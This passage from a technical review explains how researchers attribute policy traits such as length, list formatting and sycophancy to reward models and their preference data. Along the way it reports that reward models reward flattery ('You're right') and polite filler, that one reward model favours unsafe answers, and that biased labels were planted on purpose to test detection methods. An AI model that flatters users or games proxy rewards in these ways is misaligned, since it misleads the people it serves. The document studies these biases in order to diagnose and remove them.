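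Each score in such a ranking is exact, but explaining it still requires interpretation. When the question asked for the best thing, more common words scored higher in all ten models. But positive words are also more common in English, and after the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect remained significant in only two models. When the question asked for the worst thing, the same control raised the number of models with a significant effect from seven to eight. The ranking alone is no better than a regression at separating attributes that occur together.

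There are too many longer responses to try one by one, so the researchers used a search that repeatedly replaces single tokens, guided by the gradient of the score. For a prompt asking for the best thing ever, the search found a string ending "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which scored 9.7. The method is weakest here as a guide to behaviour, because a policy learns only from responses it samples, and it would practically never sample that one. Even for single words, the researchers found that fine-tuned language models tended to give high probability to common openings such as "The" and "A".

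*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using the same method, is relevant to the second step of an attribution. It compared ten reward models using word lists from psychology. As answers to positive questions, the models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons, but when the question was about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Gemma ranked "Love" highest and the one built on Llama ranked "Freedom" highest.

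The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave these words before any reward training. It also appeared when they trained their own reward models on identical data. A reward gap can therefore come partly from the starting language model, and searching the comparisons will not fully explain such a gap. One way to check is to train a second reward model on the same comparisons, starting from a different language model.

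### Looking inside the reward model

The methods so far look only at the text a reward model takes in and the number it puts out. Inside the model, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A single number in the list seldom corresponds to a concept a person would recognise, partly because a network can store more concepts than the list has numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The items are called features. For an activation h, it computes

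$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_D f$$

where f lists how active each feature is (ReLU sets negative values to zero) and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. People label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used this tool on trained policies in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. Using it this way can show what a policy has learned, but not how its reward model would have scored a text.

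In a reward model, the contribution of a feature to a score is the amount by which the score falls when one removes the feature. If dᵢ is the feature's column in W_D, one subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activation, runs the remaining layers and compares:

$$c_i = r(h) - r(h - f_i d_i)$$

Removing every feature one at a time to measure its effect takes too long, so Logan Riggs, in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), first estimated all the effects from gradients, a shortcut known as attribution patching. The reward model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on the HH-RLHF comparisons. Riggs examined six layers, each with about 32,000 features. In each layer, Riggs kept the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, then removed them one at a time to measure their actual effects.

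In one example, removing a feature that was active when the assistant wrote "I don't know" raised the score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score of repeated text and web addresses. Features for polite phrases raised the score, so a correct answer about the capital of France scored higher with "Thank you. No problem!" added. Telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake also raised the score. In most of these cases, removing the features closed only part of the score gap between the responses.

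Removing a feature shows that it affects the score, but the label is a guess about what the feature represents. Riggs tested the labels by writing new responses that should trigger the features. This worked for politeness but failed for features that seemed to represent films and famous people. A commenter on the post asked whether a person could have found the same biases by reading high-scoring responses and editing them. Riggs thought features could do better, particularly at revealing when an edit has accidentally changed something else, but gave no direct comparison.

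Another commenter counted web addresses in the training data. In 940 pairs only the rejected response contained one, and in 199 pairs only the chosen response did. The reward model therefore plausibly learned the penalty from these comparisons, although penalizing all web addresses is much cruder than the choices behind it. The reward model was small and weak, so results from it may not apply to better ones.

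Later work has applied sparse autoencoders to other trained reward models. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features related to safety, and *SteerRM* (2026) uses features to correct biases without retraining. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead builds the autoencoder into the reward model. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) ranks features by how much their average activity differs between two classes of examples, rather than removing features to test them. It found a feature for mathematical notation, among others, but doesn't claim that these features cause anything.

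Researchers who already have an attribute in mind don't need an autoencoder. *One Bias After Another* subtracted the average activation of concise answers from that of verbose ones and removed the resulting direction from the activations. In the older reward model, the correlation between score and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. This ties the model's length preference to that direction, though the direction will also reflect any other differences between the verbose and concise answers.

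### Why the choice of responses matters

The preference that any of these methods measures can depend on the prompts and responses used. Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of formatting on 512 varied prompts and found that Skywork-V2-8B favoured only bold text. On 64 prompts that asked for a guide to an everyday task, it also strongly favoured lists. The question about sleep is much closer to the second set, so an audit on varied prompts could easily miss why a policy answers it with a list.

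Training adds another difficulty because it changes the responses being scored. Suppose a reward model gives its highest score, 0 points, to answers of about 300 words, −1 to answers of 200 or 400 words, and −4 to answers of 100 words. If the starting model writes answers of 100 or 200 words, the longer ones score 3 points more. Once the policy writes answers of 300 or 400 words, the longer ones score 1 point less. Explaining how the policy came to write longer answers therefore requires samples from the period when they were growing, while predicting the effect of further training requires current samples. An audit on a fixed benchmark may use responses that differ from both.

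Lamparth and colleagues prove a strong version of this point for corrections that remove one bias from a reward. They construct four starting policies and keep the reward model, the correction and the benchmark responses the same. Any score computed from the benchmark is therefore identical in all four cases, even with perfect knowledge of the true reward. Yet after training, the correction succeeds cleanly with one starting policy and makes another worse. With the other two, it shifts the policy towards a different bias, with a net benefit in only one case. They also cite an earlier experiment in which the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, produced the weakest policy under PPO.

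They therefore recommend applying the reward to at least two different starting policies, with best-of-N or a short training run, and measuring how length, confidence and sycophancy change. Such measurements showed that their length penalty had side effects. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions also fell, from 56% to 41%, and the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

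## Reward models that score attributes separately

The methods described so far start from a finished score and work backwards. Another approach is to build the reward model so that its score is a sum of named parts. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a high score that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. A reader could see from this breakdown that the reward model favours long answers, provided that the part called "helpfulness" actually measures helpfulness.

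### ArmoRM

Their own model, ArmoRM, needs ratings of single attributes as well as comparisons. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Other datasets have ratings for honesty, safety or code readability, some from people and some from GPT-4. ArmoRM uses eight datasets with 19 attributes in total, and the ratings are rescaled from 0 to 1.

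Wang, Xiong and colleagues took an ordinary reward model built on Llama 3 8B, froze it, and replaced its single output with 19. Each output, or head, is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's last layer. They used least squares to fit each head to the ratings for one attribute, skipping responses that weren't rated on that attribute.

Most of the heads turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each,

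$$r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

and chose each λ so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset.

A small network called the gate then reads the prompt, but not the response, and produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y)$$

The researchers trained the gate on ordinary comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, so the comparisons determine how much weight each head gets. The ratings still determine what each head measures. The gate should give safety a large weight for a prompt that could easily draw out a dangerous answer, and a small weight for a mathematics problem.

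Take the list answer to the sleep question, with an invented verbosity score of 0.7, and the plain answer, with 0.2. Suppose that only three attributes have any weight for this prompt:

| Attribute | λ | Weight | List answer, adjusted score | Plain answer, adjusted score | Contribution to the list's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.80 − 0.14 = 0.66 | 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56 | +0.060 |
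| Correctness | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.85 − 0.07 = 0.78 | 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83 | −0.015 |
| Safety | 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The list answer scores 0.6 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.90, or 0.720, and the plain one scores 0.675. A multiplier, fitted together with the gate, converts the difference between two scores into log-odds. With a multiplier of 10, the list's lead of 0.045 would mean raters choose it 61% of the time.

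Because the gate takes only the prompt as input, both answers get the same weights, and the lead is exactly the sum of the contributions in the last column. Helpfulness contributes more than the whole lead. But the split depends on where one counts the verbosity penalty. If the penalty is counted separately, helpfulness contributes +0.120 and the penalty −0.075. Both splits add up to 0.045, so anyone reporting a contribution has to say which split they used.

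### Other ways to split a score

ArmoRM corrects for length after fitting its heads. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built the separation into training. Their reward model has one head for quality and one for length, and the sum of the two has to predict the raters' choices. An extra term in the loss,

$$\big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

pushes the correlation ρ between the quality score and the response's length L towards zero, and the correlation between the length score and L towards 1. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. The researchers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head alone. This only works for an attribute that a program can measure directly.

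*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) takes its attribute scores from a language model instead of human raters. The method prompts the language model to score each response on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and whether it has enough detail, then fits one weight per feature to human comparisons by logistic regression. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the largest weights on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for enough detail and 0.187 for factuality.

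In one example, a user asks about the history of the *Mona Lisa*. One answer attributes it to Leonardo da Vinci and the other to a painter who never existed. Multiplying the published feature scores by these weights shows that factuality and helpfulness each add about 0.26 to the correct answer's lead, and detail adds nothing. Many current rubric rewards have much the same structure, though developers often choose the weights themselves.

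Someone has to name the attributes in advance for all of these models. SARM, the reward model that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoids this by taking its parts from a sparse autoencoder. They first trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence in the hope of finding features of whole sentences. They then discarded all the later layers and made the reward a weighted sum of the features:

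$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i$$

Here zᵢ is the activity of feature i at the end of the response and wᵢ is its weight, learned from comparisons. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. GPT-4o labelled the features based on texts that activated them. A feature labelled "calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.00080, and one labelled "harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.00088.

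To test the weights directly, Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most closely associated with safe responses in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored a different dataset. The scores of good responses to safety prompts rose, and the other scores hardly changed.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a sparse autoencoder. It selects 256 directions whose features are active at different rates in chosen and rejected responses, measures how far a response points along each, and passes the results to a small neural network. It has less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the reward models they compared it with. But the network can combine the directions in any way, so the score is no longer a sum in which each direction has a fixed, readable weight.

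### Tracing a trait through the parts

To use a model like ArmoRM for attribution, one would save the policy at several points in training, sample responses to a fixed set of prompts, and record the average contribution of each head at step t:

$$C_k(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y)\big]$$

The rise in reward since the start is then exactly the sum of the changes in these contributions. Suppose lists go from 20% to 80% of answers to the sleep question, and every answer scores the same as its counterpart in the table. Helpfulness, the only contribution that rises, adds 0.036 and correctness subtracts 0.009, so the reward rises by 0.027.

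In a real run, many things change at once. If the policy also learned to give better advice, the helpfulness contribution would rise for that reason too, and its curve would still follow the curve for lists. It is better to compare answers with and without lists from the same checkpoint, which splits the reward gap between them into each attribute's contribution. Even then, the helpfulness head may be responding to something that accompanies the lists rather than to the lists themselves, so counterfactual pairs are as necessary here as with an opaque model.

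Because the gate's weights vary by prompt, an average over prompts can hide a preference. Suppose that on other prompts the heads give the same scores, but the gate puts 0.7 on correctness and 0.2 on helpfulness. The plain answer then leads by 0.015. Averaged over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the list leads by just 0.015, so lists look almost neutral. But the policy would learn to write lists for one kind of prompt and avoid them for the other.

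*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, has the same difficulty. It can summarise ArmoRM as the average of the model's 19 heads, but according to the documentation, no single direction describes ArmoRM, because the weights on the heads change with the prompt. The library therefore also provides each head separately.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that the weights in an ideal reward depend on the two responses as well as the prompt. For example, a rater might ignore coherence when both answers are coherent. A gate that takes only the prompt as input can't represent this, and one that also took the responses would lose the exact split.

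### Whether the parts deserve their names

The more serious problem is that ratings of different attributes can be strongly correlated. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a later collection by the HelpSteer team, at least three people rated each response. Its helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, up from 0.85 in the original HelpSteer. That is higher than the agreement between two raters on helpfulness itself, which is 0.79, though the two statistics aren't strictly comparable.

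HelpSteer2 suggests that nearly all the responses were coherent, so their helpfulness depended largely on their correctness. Raters may also give an answer they like higher scores on every attribute, which psychologists call a halo effect. Either way, a model can learn little from such data about how correctness and helpfulness differ.

This also makes the weights hard to interpret. For training policies, HelpSteer2 combines the heads of its reward model as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. Correctness has the largest weight, but swapping it with the helpfulness weight would hardly change the score of any response. Computed from the human ratings, the sum of the first two terms has a correlation of about 0.98 with helpfulness alone and 0.99 with correctness alone.

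Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found evidence that marks on separate attributes partly reflect a common impression but also carry some information of their own. They analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated responses from 21 language models and marked their preferred response on seven attributes. Models with high marks on one attribute tended to have high marks on the others. After subtracting this common impression, they found that people who said they cared about an attribute still gave relatively higher ratings to models that others had marked as strong on it.

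The same data show how a head could learn to score length as if it were another attribute. People perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, and responses with lists as slightly more helpful. Of the 12 text features the researchers measured, length had the strongest correlation with perceived factuality. The density of numbers and names, which they had chosen to represent factual content, had almost no relation to it. The correlations are small, and longer answers may well contain more facts. But a head trained on these ratings would probably score length to some extent, and an audit would report that score as "factuality".

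The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in HelpSteer and only 0.06 in HelpSteer2, so the choice of ratings matters as much for separating attributes as the design of the model. ArmoRM has separate helpfulness heads for HelpSteer, which 200 people rated, and for another dataset that GPT-4 rated, because the raters had followed different instructions. Two heads with the same name can therefore measure different things.

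A head whose scores don't correlate with length across a dataset can still favour the longer of two responses. ODIN's quality head has almost no correlation with length across the test set. Its ranking matched the raters' 82.4% of the time when they had chosen the longer response, but only 45.4% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. Since raters chose the longer response in 66% of pairs, these figures imply that the quality head scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for an ordinary reward model. This is probably because the training penalised the correlation over batches of mixed prompts, not within single prompts. ArmoRM's verbosity correction, which its developers also fitted to a whole dataset, could have the same weakness.

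Labels from a language model also need checking. When Go and colleagues used a smaller scorer, the largest weight in their model was +0.42, for a feature called "fail-to-consider-context". Unless a high score on that feature means that the response does consider the context, the scorer was rating something else, perhaps general quality. One SARM feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations", but the texts that activate it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature responds to polite closings, a policy could get that part of the reward without addressing ethics.

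### Accuracy and tests on policies

Splitting the score costs little accuracy, and some of these models did better than the opaque ones their developers compared them with:

| Model | Test | Result | Opaque comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | RewardBench | 89.0 | 83.6 (model of the same size that supplied its frozen layers) |
| ODIN, quality head | Held-out human comparisons | 69.2% | 70.1% (same training data) |
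| Compositional model, Flan-T5 scorer | Win rate after best-of-16 | 74% | 59% (same language model and data) |
| SARM, 4 billion parameters | RewardBench 2 | 73.6 | 71.8 (Skywork-Llama-8B) |

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of scoring attributes separately. ArmoRM learned from 19 kinds of rating as well as preference comparisons. Another language model, Claude 2, judged the compositional model's win rate. The best evidence that interpretable parts can help comes from SARM, whose score fell from 73.6 to 68.4 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size. Their table doesn't include the newer opaque model Skywork-V2-8B.

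The older designs have fallen behind. ArmoRM scores 66.5 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. QRM, a later model that also predicts separate attributes, scores 70.7.

Much less is known about how policies behave when trained on such rewards. The main experiments on ArmoRM and SARM only score fixed responses, and Go and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, which doesn't train the policy. Liu and colleagues did train policies, but used SparseRM only to filter the pairs for DPO.

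The HelpSteer2 team trained a policy with PPO on their weighted sum. Its answers stayed about the same length, as one might expect since verbosity hardly mattered in the ratings. But its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 60.3% to 56.3%, even though correctness had the largest weight in the reward. The team suspects the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions. A policy trained with DPO on pairs ranked by the same sum scored 63.3%, so the reward alone can't explain the fall. The team didn't report how each head's contribution changed during training, which might have shown whether the correctness score was rising while the test result fell.

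ODIN comes closest to confirming an attribution. GPT-4 judged policies trained on its quality head to be better than policies of similar answer length trained on an ordinary reward model, under both PPO and another algorithm. Eight students who compared a sample of the answers also preferred those from the quality-head policies. This suggests that discarding the length head removed part of the reward for length alone. But ODIN chose length in advance and used a separately trained reward model as its baseline. A direct test would train one policy on the sum of the two heads and another on the quality head alone. None of these experiments used the recorded contributions to identify the head responsible for a trait, then retrained without that head to see whether the trait disappeared.

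## Tracing a reward model's preferences to the comparison data

Suppose counterfactual pairs have confirmed that a reward model favours lists in answers to practical questions. The next place to look for the cause is the comparisons it was trained on, but there may be 100,000 of them.

Researchers search the comparison data in two ways. Some look across the whole dataset for response attributes that correlate with being chosen. This can reveal preferences nobody suspected, but it doesn't involve the reward model. Others rank individual comparisons by how much each contributed to one of a particular reward model's preferences, which works only for a preference someone has already identified.

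### Describing a whole dataset

If the suspected attribute is easy to detect, one can take the pairs where only one response has it and count how often that response was preferred. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a three-step method that doesn't require suspecting a particular attribute in advance.

The researchers first convert both responses in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. If both answers to the sleep question recommend regular bedtimes, that advice largely cancels out, and the difference mostly reflects what only one answer has, such as a list. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if response A has more of the attribute it represents and negative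 if response B does.

In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the responses differ. Another language model uses that description to label 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the description only if the labels correlate significantly with the feature. About 20 of the 32 features pass. The mean correlation is only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough, and the researchers advise reading the pairs they are based on.

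The third step brings in the raters' choices, with a separate logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell)$$

Here z_j is the value of feature j and ℓ is the difference in word count. The researchers convert β_j into a change in win rate, the predicted increase in how often raters choose a response that has more of the attribute, at equal length. In Community Alignment, for example, emphasising practical steps over advice about mindset adds 17 percentage points to the win rate.

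If raters prefer long answers, a regression without the length term would make anything common in long answers look popular. But the term can also hide a real preference. If raters like thorough answers, and being thorough takes more words, the regression will attribute part of that preference to length.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, PRISM, Community Alignment and a collection of Reddit comments ranked by votes. They tested how well the features predict raters' choices by measuring the AUC, which is the probability that a random pair in which response A won is given a higher predicted chance of A winning than a random pair in which response B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, and a fine-tuned reward model averaged 0.766. The features therefore miss about a third of the reward model's improvement over guessing,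 and the cause of a trait could be in the part they miss.

Some raters in Community Alignment explained why they chose a response. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. The method did not use the explanations, so this is good evidence that many of the features describe things raters noticed.

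The method suits some traits better than others. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. They also embedded only the responses, not the prompts. Adding the prompt and terms for its interaction with the response raised the average AUC by less than 0.01, though the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. Neither omission should matter much for lists or tone, but both matter for sycophancy, because whether an answer flatters a false belief depends on what the user believes and whether that belief is false.

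A dictionary of 32 features may also be too small to capture a rare trait. With 128 features, the Community Alignment data gave 72 distinct descriptions instead of 24, although the larger dictionary didn't predict choices any better.

### What raters could choose and what they chose

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters expressed. If both responses in every pair are lists, the choices can't show whether raters like lists. Shapira and colleagues' statistic for agreement uses only mixed pairs for the same reason. The first two steps of Movva and colleagues' method don't use the labels, so a developer can run them before paying raters.

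PRISM and Community Alignment show how much this depends on where the responses come from. Both projects gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses come from many language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment instructed one model to write four answers to each prompt that expressed diverse values. Those answers are fairly consistent in style but differ in content, such as whether they discuss social justice. A reward model trained only on Community Alignment would therefore have much less opportunity to learn how people feel about evasive answers.

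The expressed preferences also need interpretation. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, one of the largest negative effects. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request, as it might be in an answer to someone who just wanted travel tips. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The raters' choices were reasonable, but a reward model trained on them could learn to give lower scores to responses that emphasise sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

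In HH-RLHF, responses that express uncertainty or deflect lose 14 points. Riggs found a similar preference inside a reward model trained on the same comparisons, where removing a feature for "I don't know" raised the score. The agreement between the comparison data and the reward model is stronger evidence than either finding alone. It is still unclear whether the raters disliked uncertainty itself or only disliked unhelpful answers, many of which happened to express it.

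Some preferences reverse between datasets. A flippant joke helps a response on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurts it in HH-RLHF, and preferences about refusals conflict too. Anyone tracing a trait in a reward model trained on a mixture should therefore analyse each source separately, because opposite preferences can cancel out when the sources are combined.

Raters within one dataset disagree as well. Movva and colleagues fitted a separate effect for each Community Alignment rater and found the most disagreement over whether responses should use paragraphs or lists. Most raters favoured lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A single reward model trained on all their comparisons will learn the average preference, and the policy will then give lists to everyone.

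### From correlation to intervention

Like regressions on a reward model's scores, these show only correlations. Each includes only one feature besides length, so a feature's coefficient also reflects the effects of other features that accompany it. When the researchers put the ten strongest features of each of five datasets into joint regressions, 47 of the 50 remained significant. Few of the strongest features therefore duplicate one another, but a joint regression still can't separate their effects from those of unmeasured attributes.

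Tracing a trait raises two causal questions: why the raters chose as they did, and whether a pattern in their choices caused the reward model's preference. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature whether or not that feature influenced the raters. The second question is easier to test, because researchers can change the comparisons and retrain the reward model.

They did this for refusals in Chatbot Arena, where a response that refuses a request loses 31 points, the largest effect they found in that dataset. They read the pairs with the highest values of this feature and found that one response typically refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the less safe one. They flipped the labels of up to 1,000 such pairs, so that the refusal won, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified dataset. The data came from two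 public releases with about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering.

On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25% right, the reward model trained on the original labels got 8.9%, so it was favouring unsafe answers. After 1,000 flips, accuracy rose to 46.2%. Performance on the benchmark's other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

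This is direct evidence that a small, identifiable group of comparisons can determine the direction of a reward model's preference. It doesn't measure how much the original labels contributed, because flipping a label adds a preference for refusal as well as removing one against it. Deleting the same pairs would have been a cleaner test. RewardBench 2 tests only reward models, and the researchers didn't train a policy on either version, so the experiment can't show whether a policy would have become safer or would have started refusing harmless requests too.

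### Asking a language model for the reasons

An alternative to the autoencoder is to have a language model guess why raters chose what they did. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses according to a written list of principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this backwards. They start with the judgements and look for a short list of principles c that would reproduce them:

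$$\max_c\; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with } |c| \le n$$

Here p_o stands for the raters' choices, p_M(c) for the choices language model M makes when told to follow c, and n for the maximum number of principles.

The algorithm approximates the solution in five steps. A language model reads each comparison and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and has the language model apply each of these to all the comparisons. It then discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons or don't help reproduce the choices, and ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions.

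To check that the principles contain real information, Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a sample of AlpacaEval comparisons. Without the principles, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time. With principles derived from 65 of these comparisons, it agreed with the reversed labels on 65 other comparisons 66% of the time. The principles brought no improvement on the original labels, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of them. The test is weakest when the raters' preferences match the language model's own.

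Different lists of principles can also fit the same choices equally well. Some of the lists for AlpacaEval included a preference for verbose or redundant answers, which the raters probably didn't apply consciously. The same principle can fit one dataset but not another. Where it applied, the principle of choosing the response that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" matched the raters' choices 58% of the time in PRISM but 41% in Chatbot Arena.

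Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking ten features from each on five datasets. Tested separately, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the choices, against 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When both sets were in the same regressions, the figures were 34 and 21. The principles from Inverse Constitutional AI tended to be general, such as answering the question directly with specifics, and none captured the preference for unsafe answers in Chatbot Arena. But Movva and colleagues were evaluating their own method, and Inverse Constitutional AI did better in the joint regression on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with 8 significant features to their 4. Using both methods seems sensible, since each found predictive features that the other lacked.

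*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) addresses the underlying difficulty that two options usually differ in many ways at once. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably cares about class sizes, not alphabetical order, but nothing in a standard preference model rules out alphabetical order as the reason. Language models have learned a good deal of common sense about which reasons are plausible, and the method uses it to limit the possible explanations.

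A language model is given two options, but not which one anyone chose, and lists reasons for picking each. It condenses the reasons from many pairs into 10 or 15 named dimensions, then judges which of two options scores higher on each. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best matches those judgements. To learn someone's preferences, one fits their choices using only these directions.

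In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, this predicted held-out choices better than the same number of random directions did, by 8.1 and 6.8 percentage points. The researchers also derived 15 dimensions for language model responses, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, but didn't test them on people's choices. These dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 15% to 17% in the other domains. Low coverage needn't be a failure, since most of the variation may be in subject matter unrelated to quality, but the dimensions still leave out most of the ways two responses can differ.

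The film experiment gives a reason for caution about asking raters to confirm an explanation. Some participants could approve or remove the preferences the model had inferred from their choices. Their corrections didn't improve its predictions (a change of −0.7 points, not significant), yet the participants clearly preferred the summaries that included the corrections.

### Ranking individual comparisons

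A description of the raters' preferences doesn't show which comparisons gave a particular reward model its taste for lists. The direct way to find out would be to remove each comparison in turn and train the reward model again, which for 15,000 comparisons would mean 15,000 training runs. Min and colleagues instead use an influence function, which estimates what would happen if one comparison d counted slightly more in training:

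$$\mathcal{I}(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell(d)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ(d) describes how the loss on this comparison changes with each of the reward model's weights. H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying the gradient by −H⁻¹ gives the shift in those weights. The last factor, ∇L_val, converts this shift into a change in the loss on a separate validation set. A comparison with positive influence makes the reward model worse on the validation set, and one with negative influence makes it better.

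Suppose a toy reward model has a single weight, the bonus it gives a list. It trains on 100 comparisons between a list and a plain answer. The list won 62 of them, so the bonus comes out at 0.49. The validation set is one comparison that the plain answer won. Each training comparison that the list won has an influence of +1.0 on the validation loss, and each one that the plain answer won has an influence of −1.6. Removing a comparison lowers its weight by 1/100, so removing one of the list's wins should reduce the validation loss by about 0.010. Retraining on the other 99 comparisons reduces it from 0.968 to 0.958.

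The same example shows why the validation set has to consist of comparisons in which the good response lacks the trait. If the list had won the validation comparison, the signs would be reversed, and the list's wins would look helpful. If the validation set had the same mix as the training data, with 62 wins for the list in every 100, every influence would be zero, because training has already minimised the loss on that mix. A random sample of the raters' choices therefore can't expose their bias, because the sample contains the same bias.

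Min and colleagues built two such sets from HH-RLHF. To look for length bias, they used 2,629 comparisons in which the chosen response was both helpful and short. For sycophancy, they used 171 in which it was helpful and objective. They then made two biased versions of a set of 15,000 training comparisons. In one, they flipped 6.56% of the labels (about 980) so that the longer response won. In the other, they flipped 4.17% (about 630) so that the more sycophantic response won. They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on each version.

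Computing H exactly is infeasible for a model of this size, so the researchers approximated it. They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression takes about 11 hours, but computing the influences afterwards takes a minute and a half. Checking a second suspected trait should therefore take little extra time.

Ranking the comparisons by influence detected the planted labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. Methods based on finding unusual or uncertain comparisons reached about 0.6. At the same false positive rate, influence also caught more of the planted labels than GPT-4o, by 5 percentage points for length and 15 for sycophancy.

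An AUC of 0.71 is still too low to judge any single comparison reliably. Such a detector might catch 60% of the planted sycophantic labels while flagging 30% of the others. Only about 375 of its nearly 4,700 flags, or 8%, would then be correct. The ranking is therefore more useful for choosing which comparisons to read first than for deciding which to delete.

The source of the validation set mattered more than its size. About 50 comparisons were enough, but the AUC fell to 0.62 when the researchers took the validation set from HelpSteer2 instead of HH-RLHF.

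They also tried the method on the original HH-RLHF labels. They took the 100 comparisons that did most to worsen performance on the set of short, helpful responses, and asked people to judge them again:

| | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method clearly finds questionable labels in real data, but it is less clear that length bias caused them. The validation responses were helpful as well as short, so a comparison could rank high because a rater chose a worse answer for some other reason. In the most harmful comparisons, the long responses that raters chose were often less accurate too. Of the 100 labels, 38 were right, so a comparison can push a reward model towards a bias even when the rater made no mistake.

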